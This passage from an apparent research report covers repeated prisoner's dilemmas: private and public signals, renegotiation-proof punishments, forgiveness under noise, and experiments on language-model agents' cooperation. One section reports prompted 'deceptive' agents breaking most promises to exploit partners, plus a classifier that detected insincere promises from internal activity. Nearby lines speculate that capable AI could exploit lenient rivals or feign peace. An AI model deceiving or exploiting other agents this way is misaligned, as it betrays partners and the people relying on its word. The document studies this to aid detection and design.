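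Game theorists have escaped this problem by making players exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so that they are willing to let a private alarm decide. Michele Piccione, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, published constructions of this kind in 2002. In the running game at δ = 0.99, it would work like this:

- A player who is cooperating switches to defecting with probability 1.22% after an alarm, and otherwise continues.
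- A player who is defecting switches back to cooperating with probability 0.61% after a round without an alarm, and otherwise continues.

These probabilities make the immediate gain from defecting equal to the later loss, whatever the other player is currently doing. Each player is therefore always willing to follow the plan, and the value is again 2.89.

The balance depends on knowing δ exactly. If the true value is 0.98, the later loss is too small and both players prefer to defect in every round. If it is 0.995, both prefer to cooperate in every round, so neither would carry out the punishments that made cooperation worthwhile.

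Cavounidis and colleagues show that this fragility is unavoidable in games like the prisoner's dilemma. They consider only *Blackwell equilibria*, in which the players' strategies remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor. If every private signal is always possible and the signals are conditionally independent, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is the one-round equilibrium in every round. In the running game, this means mutual defection forever, which rules out feuds as well as cooperation.

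Public signals are much less restrictive. The two-round punishment with the shared alarm is an equilibrium at every δ above about 0.69, so it is a Blackwell equilibrium. Sharing evidence can therefore help even if it doesn't make the evidence more accurate.

The requirement still has some effect when signals are public. Cavounidis and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which a good signal appears 90% of the time if both players cooperate, 80% if one does and 10% if neither does. One player's defection is therefore much easier to notice when the other is also defecting. The players can gain slightly by defecting occasionally, because this makes cheating easier to detect. This again requires exact indifference, and it fails if they don't know δ precisely.

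The negative result for private signals assumes that the signals are conditionally independent, which Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge is a special case. They also give an example in which the players of a different game, hawk-dove, can sustain the cooperative outcome in every second round if δ is at least 18/23, or about 0.78. Private logs kept by two AI systems would often be correlated, for example because the same network failure affects both. The result is most worrying for systems that share no evidence, have unrelated sources of error and know little about each other's patience.

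### Do people use correlated evidence?

Players' signals can be more useful evidence when they are correlated. Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed that players can sustain cooperation by reporting their private signals to each other if those signals match more closely when the players take the same action. In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested a simpler version in which all signals were public, so nobody could lie about them.

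One study analysed 136 participants, mostly students at the University of Konstanz, who played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with an 80% chance of another round. Each round produced a public signal about each player's action, which was wrong 20% of the time. Pairs could chat for two minutes before each game.

In one version the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same action and were independent otherwise. A mismatch therefore proved that one player had cooperated and the other had defected. Players could use a version of grim trigger in which they ignored bad signals and punished only after a mismatch, so two cooperators would never punish each other by mistake. With the payoffs used, cooperation could be an equilibrium at a δ of 0.54 or higher with correlated signals, but only at 0.81 or higher with independent ones. At 0.8,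 theory predicted more cooperation with correlated signals.

| | Correlated signals | Independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation | 78% | 79% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal about the partner only | 33% | 79% |
| Players who always cooperated (estimate) | 26% | 76% |
| Players who reacted to mismatches (estimate) | 56% | 5% |
| Fall in cooperation over the first five rounds | 19 points | 9 points |

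(The last four rows cover the final three games, when the players had experience.)

More than half of the players with correlated signals understood how to use the mismatches, but overall cooperation did not rise. When a bad signal could prove that somebody had defected, players punished it, usually by refusing to cooperate for the rest of the game. With independent signals, they mostly gave their partners the benefit of the doubt, although in theory this would invite cheating.

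The independent version was very close to the threshold (0.80 against 0.81), and the chat may have made people kinder to their partners. Cooperation was also already high without correlation, which left limited room for improvement. A test without chat and with a continuation probability well below 0.8 but above 0.54 would show more clearly whether better evidence helps when leniency is harder to sustain.

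## Whether a feud, once begun, can end

Two players in the feud that averages −2.75 each would both gain 5.75 per round by switching to cooperation, so if they can talk, it is unclear why they would go on fighting. Subgame perfection doesn't explain this, because it requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. Economists call it *renegotiation* when players agree, partway through a game, to replace their plan with one they both prefer.

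### Punishments that both players would cancel

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, studied two players who can talk after every round. They call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leaves the players with a future worse for both than one it would give them after a different history. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently proposed the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*.

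Grim trigger fails this test. It gives the players 3 each if nobody has defected and 1 each if somebody has. After a defection, either player could suggest overlooking it and cooperating again, and both would gain by agreeing. But if both expect this, a defector gains 2 and loses nothing, so the threat no longer deters anyone. The threat of a round of mutual Harm also fails, because both players would rather skip the round.

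Ray (2006) gives a two-round example in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes. In the first round the players can earn 4 each, although either could get 5 by deviating. The second round has two equilibria, one paying 3 each and the other 1 each, so the players can reward cooperation with the first and punish deviation with the second. This works if they talk only once, at the start. If they can talk again before the second round, they will choose the equilibrium that pays 3 even after a deviation, so the threat of punishment no longer deters deviation and cooperation in the first round collapses.

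The feud cycle of three rounds of Harm and one of Defect also fails the test. Both players are better off just before the round of Defect than at the start of a cycle, so they would agree to skip ahead to that round. If they did so every time, they would defect forever and earn 1 each.

### Making the offender pay

Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) showed that players who are patient enough can sustain any feasible, individually rational outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with punishments that benefit the punisher. This refuted Farrell's 1983 conjecture that only mutual defection could survive renegotiation.

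The punishment is a penance in which the offender cooperates while the victim defects, like the repayments between players with separate alarms. In the running game, the victim gets 5 from a round of penance but would get only 3 by pardoning the offender immediately, so it has no reason to do so.

A player who defects gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round, which deters defection if δ is at least 2/3. The offender accepts the penance because refusing would gain it 1 but bring another round of penance, in which it would lose 3. If a public coin toss sometimes extends the penance, the threshold falls to 0.5, the same as for grim trigger. If the victim uses Harm while the offender cooperates, the threshold falls further, to 2/7, the same as for the threat of mutual Harm. The offender then gets −4 and the victim gets 4, which is more than the victim would get from a pardon.

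The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable to cooperation under renegotiation, because the same action can hurt the offender and reward the victim. Farrell and Maskin found that renegotiation limits cooperation more in other games. When two firms compete by choosing quantities, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least a ninth of it. When they compete on price, the minimum is almost a third. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, renegotiation rules out everything except the one-round equilibrium. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general result and repaired the proof under slightly stricter conditions.

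### A feud that survives the test

Weak renegotiation-proofness does not rule out every feud. Suppose the players take turns attacking, with one using Harm while the other defects. Each averages about −1.5. A player who skips its turn to attack is attacked twice in a row before its next turn. Skipping gains 1, but the extra attack makes skipping unprofitable if δ is at least about 0.77.

The two players together lose 3 in every round of this feud, whatever has happened before. Skipping any part of the plan would therefore help one player only by hurting the other, so the players would never agree to it. They remain in the feud as long as they compare only the futures that their current plan contains.

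Farrell and Maskin's stricter test lets players compare that plan with others. An equilibrium is *strongly renegotiation-proof* if no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium would make both players better off at any point. The alternating attacks fail this test, since cooperation backed by penance gives both players more. But some games, including price competition between very patient firms, have no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Bernheim and Ray proposed a more permissive test that some set of equilibria always passes. In the prisoner's dilemma, at some intermediate discount factors, only cyclical behaviour passes it.

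### Who makes the offer

All these tests assume that players will switch to a better plan whenever one exists, without anyone having to propose or accept it. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2014) adds these steps. After each round, one player may get a chance to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or refuses. A bad equilibrium can then survive if it punishes a player for making an offer and rewards the other for refusing it. Both sides may avoid proposing a truce that would help them, because each expects to be treated worse for asking.

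Rewarding players for refusing offers can sustain a feud only up to a point, because a player can always offer its rival the outcome the rival likes best, and no reward for refusing can be better than that. In the running game, A could offer to cooperate forever while B defects, which gives A 0 and B 5. Very patient players who often get the chance to make offers therefore cannot be held below 0. By Safronov and Strulovici's theorem, any feasible outcome that gives both players more than 0 can survive. That includes mutual cooperation, permanent mutual defection, and mild feuds such as one round of Harm in every six, but not the feud that averages −2.75.

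The deep feud can last only if chances to make an offer are rare. At a δ of 0.99, they must come up less than about once in 550 rounds, according to the theorem's formula. Keeping a channel open between two hostile AI systems could therefore prevent the worst feuds, although it wouldn't guarantee cooperation.

This conclusion depends on the assumption that players carry out any proposal they have accepted. Farrell and Maskin describe a model by Geir Asheim in which either player can insist at any time on returning to the original plan. One side could accept a truce, cheat while the other was cooperating, and then demand a return to the old plan, under which the cheating would go unpunished. If both sides foresee this, neither will agree to the truce. In groups, some members may also make a separate deal at the others' expense. For this reason, Farrell and Maskin doubted that their tests were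 suitable for more than two players.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Many feuds might begin with an error, even between players who both prefer to cooperate. Suppose two tit-for-tat players occasionally do the opposite of what they intend. One mistaken defection leaves them taking turns to defect, just as a deliberate one would. A second mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. If it leads to mutual defection, both players keep defecting until one of them makes another mistake.

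In the long run the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Their average payoff in the running game is

(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25

This holds no matter how rare the mistakes are, because rarer mistakes delay both the first breakdown and every recovery. In *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, Molander (1985) showed that even arbitrarily low levels of noise make tit-for-tat do drastically worse, and that some unconditional generosity solves the problem without inviting exploitation.

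Suppose a player follows tit-for-tat but forgives each defection with probability g. If mistakes are very rare and the players very patient, two conditions limit how large g can be:

- A rival that defects once gains 2. With probability 1 − g it then gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round. Defecting doesn't pay if 3(1 − g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most 1 − 2/3.
- A rival that always defects gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. This is no more than 3 if g is at most 1/2.

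The most generous safe value is therefore min(1 − 2/3, 1/2) = 1/3. Less patient players can safely forgive less. The limit is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9, and at δ = 2/3 any forgiveness is unsafe.

*Contrition* is another way to recover. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the other's retaliation and keeps cooperating, so the exchange ends after one reply. The table shows average payoffs when two players use the same strategy, leaving Harm aside.

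| Chance of a mistake | Tit-for-tat | Forgives 10% of defections | Forgives a third | Contrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 2.91 | 2.97 | 2.98 |
| 5% | 2.25 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 2.90 |
| 10% | 2.25 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 2.81 |

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared these approaches using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, but contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more quickly when the other players had adapted.

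*Pavlov* is a strategy that changes its action whenever its last payoff was low. Two Pavlov players return to cooperation two rounds after a mistake. But in this report's example game, a player that defects against Pavlov gains 2 and then loses 2 in the next round, so defecting raises its total discounted payoff at any δ below 1.

Contrition works only if the player that made the mistake knows it. Suppose A's logs wrongly record a defection by B. A retaliates, and B sees an unprovoked defection. Each now thinks the other is at fault and waits for it to make amends. Two AI systems with separate and unreliable logs could get stuck this way, so they would need generosity or shared evidence as well.

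Forgiveness matters even more when players can use Harm. If both answer Harm with Harm, one accidental attack starts a series of alternating attacks in which each player averages 0, compared with 2.5 for alternating defections. But harsh retaliation also lets players forgive more often. A player who attacks a cooperator gains only 1 and loses 7 if the other retaliates, so very patient players could forgive up to six attacks in seven and still deter deliberate ones.

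### Forgiving while keeping count

A player that forgives at random treats every defection alike. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2016) studies a player that keeps count of defections. One player's costs change over time, and only that player knows when. Sometimes they rise so much that mutual cooperation is no longer worthwhile, but the player cannot explain this to its partner. The partner sees a hostile act and cannot tell whether it is justified or opportunistic.

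In the equilibria that Escobar and Llanes construct, the partner forgives such acts but keeps count of them, and punishes only when there are more of them than changing costs could plausibly explain. Without communication, even very patient players lose something, but they don't waste payoffs on long punishments, so they have little to renegotiate.

The model fits the informal truces of the First World War. Soldiers in opposing trenches often held their fire, and commanders who noticed would order raids. The other side couldn't tell whether a raid had been ordered or was a betrayal, and high command severely punished communication with the enemy. In the model, peace can return when the attacking side stops its attacks, which shows that its commanders have left, or after both sides have fought for a fixed period. Escobar and Llanes cite evidence that soldiers kept count of the attacks they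 received. An AI system whose operator sometimes orders it to break an agreement would give its rival much the same problem.

### What people do after a betrayal

Human experiments also favour patience with errors. In one laboratory study of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a computer reversed one in eight of the players' choices, one in 16, or none, depending on the version. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. Players saw their partners' actual moves but not their intended ones. The experimenters also varied the benefit of cooperating from 1.5 to 4 times its cost.

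People cooperated much more in versions of the game where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and in those versions cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were *lenient*, meaning that players using them did not retaliate after the first defection. Many were also *forgiving*, meaning that players tried to return to cooperation after punishing.

Leniency worked partly because few people took full advantage of it. If a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, a rival can defect every other round without being punished. A capable AI system might find this weakness more reliably than students do.

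In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found that errors reduced people's cooperation when their partner played strict tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect. The harm therefore came partly from the partner's rule, which a designer of AI systems could choose.

### Long memories

Language models seem slow to resume cooperation after a defection. In a 2025 study of ten-round games, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 would not cooperate again with an opponent that had defected once, even if the opponent cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 was more willing to resume cooperation when told that the other player could make mistakes. The model is now long outdated, but newer work has found related problems.

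*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how cooperation depends on the number of past rounds a model can see. Copies of seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at or above 95% at every history length the researchers compared. They classed the other 18 as harmed by longer histories.

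The table shows cooperation rates when the models could see 2 or 80 past rounds in two of the games, a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 rounds | Public goods, 2 rounds | Public goods, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 4% |
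| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 100% | 83% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the closest of the four to the running game, longer histories hurt only two of the seven models. The other five almost never defected, so they had no feuds to recover from, and their perfect scores don't show whether they could end one. The count of 18 also includes some small changes, such as the fall in Mistral 7B's trust game cooperation from 38% to 35%.

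To find the cause, Liu and colleagues kept the trust game's history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the problem was the content of the history, not its length. Step-by-step reasoning often reduced cooperation. In one game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time when it answered directly and 7% of the time when it reasoned first. The models tended to list past defections in their reasoning, which may have made retaliation easier to justify.

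There are still good reasons to let AI systems remember past rounds. The models mostly defected when they could see no history, and Escobar and Llanes's method of keeping count needs a long record. Mistral 7B also improved without losing its memory. After researchers trained it on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game, its cooperation rate when it could see 80 past rounds rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games. However, most of those examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate whatever its partner did. Testing it against a partner that kept defecting would help settle this.

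### Messages and apologies

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines whether talking helps models recover from errors. Pairs of agents based on Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds with the running game's payoffs but without Harm, and a computer reversed 10% of their actions. The agents knew that unintended actions could happen. Neutral agents were told only to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents to avoid exploiting others, and deceptive agents to mislead others. In one version, each agent could send a one-sentence message each round.

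After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. At those rates, an agent would take about 11 rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages, and between four and five with them. In one game without messages, two neutral agents each retaliated as the other tried to make peace, and by round 20 they had settled into mutual defection for the rest of the game. In a game with messages, one agent announced a defection but said it hoped to cooperate afterwards, and both returned to cooperation in the next round.

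Deceptive agents used the same messages to keep exploiting their partners. They broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, compared with about 1% for neutral agents and none for benevolent ones. Their partners could respond by defecting, so the deceptive agents did not gain for long. They gained much more in a four-player game where everyone shared the benefit of cleaning up pollution. A single deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 per round without messages and 7.1 with them, because the others could not exclude it.

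The deceptive agents' written reasoning did not show which promises they meant to break, but a simple classifier trained on their internal activity separated the broken promises from the sincere ones perfectly. However, only 25 of the 1,261 promises were sincere. If the result holds up with more data and with models that try to hide their intentions, AI systems that can inspect each other might be able to tell a real peace offer from a trick.

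An offender may be able to end a feud without words by making amends through its actions. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro choose how much to produce in a shared market. Two agents gradually cut their output from 5 each, the one-round equilibrium, to 3.75 each, which maximised their joint profit. The researchers then made one agent's rival raise its output to 5.625, and the agent retaliated by producing 5. When the rival cut its output to 2.5 in the next round, the agent went back to 3.75.

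This resembles van Damme's penance. The offender produces 2.5 and earns about 22, while the victim produces 3.75 and earns about 33, compared with 28 each under cooperation. But this was one controlled test of a single betrayal and apology. The agent may also have been following instructions, since an example prompt that Yao and colleagues print for a similar game includes instructions to match cooperative bids and punish exploitation. The agent also began to defect as the known last round approached.

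### How far these results reach

The results about strategies apply to agents of any ability. Two strict tit-for-tat players average 2.25 whether they are simple programs or far more capable than people. Greater ability may, however, help them notice that the strategy is failing and agree on a better one.

It is much harder to predict how often advanced AI systems would forgive. Gemma 3 12B played poorly even by the standards of simple rules. Two neutral agents averaged 2.33 per round in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' results, barely more than strict tit-for-tat and well below the 2.74 that generous tit-for-tat would earn with the same error rate. Benevolent agents intended to cooperate in only about a third of rounds, even with messages. A more capable model might avoid these failures, so they are weak evidence that advanced systems would become trapped in a feud.

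The results don't show that the problem disappears as models improve. GPT-OSS-120B is six times the size of GPT-OSS-20B and did much better in the prisoner's dilemma, but with a long history it cooperated as rarely as the smaller model in the public goods game. Reasoning also sometimes reduced cooperation. A system that is better at making peace may also be better at pretending to do so.

The experiments also leave out most of what would make a feud between AI systems hard to end. None included an action like Harm. The agents had no lasting goals that a rival had damaged, and most played against copies of the same model, which may make a partner easier to predict. Thirty rounds, or even 500, are few for systems that might interact every second. The clearest practical finding is that recovery depended heavily on things a designer can change, such as whether the agents could exchange messages,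 what their records contained and whether they knew that mistakes were possible.
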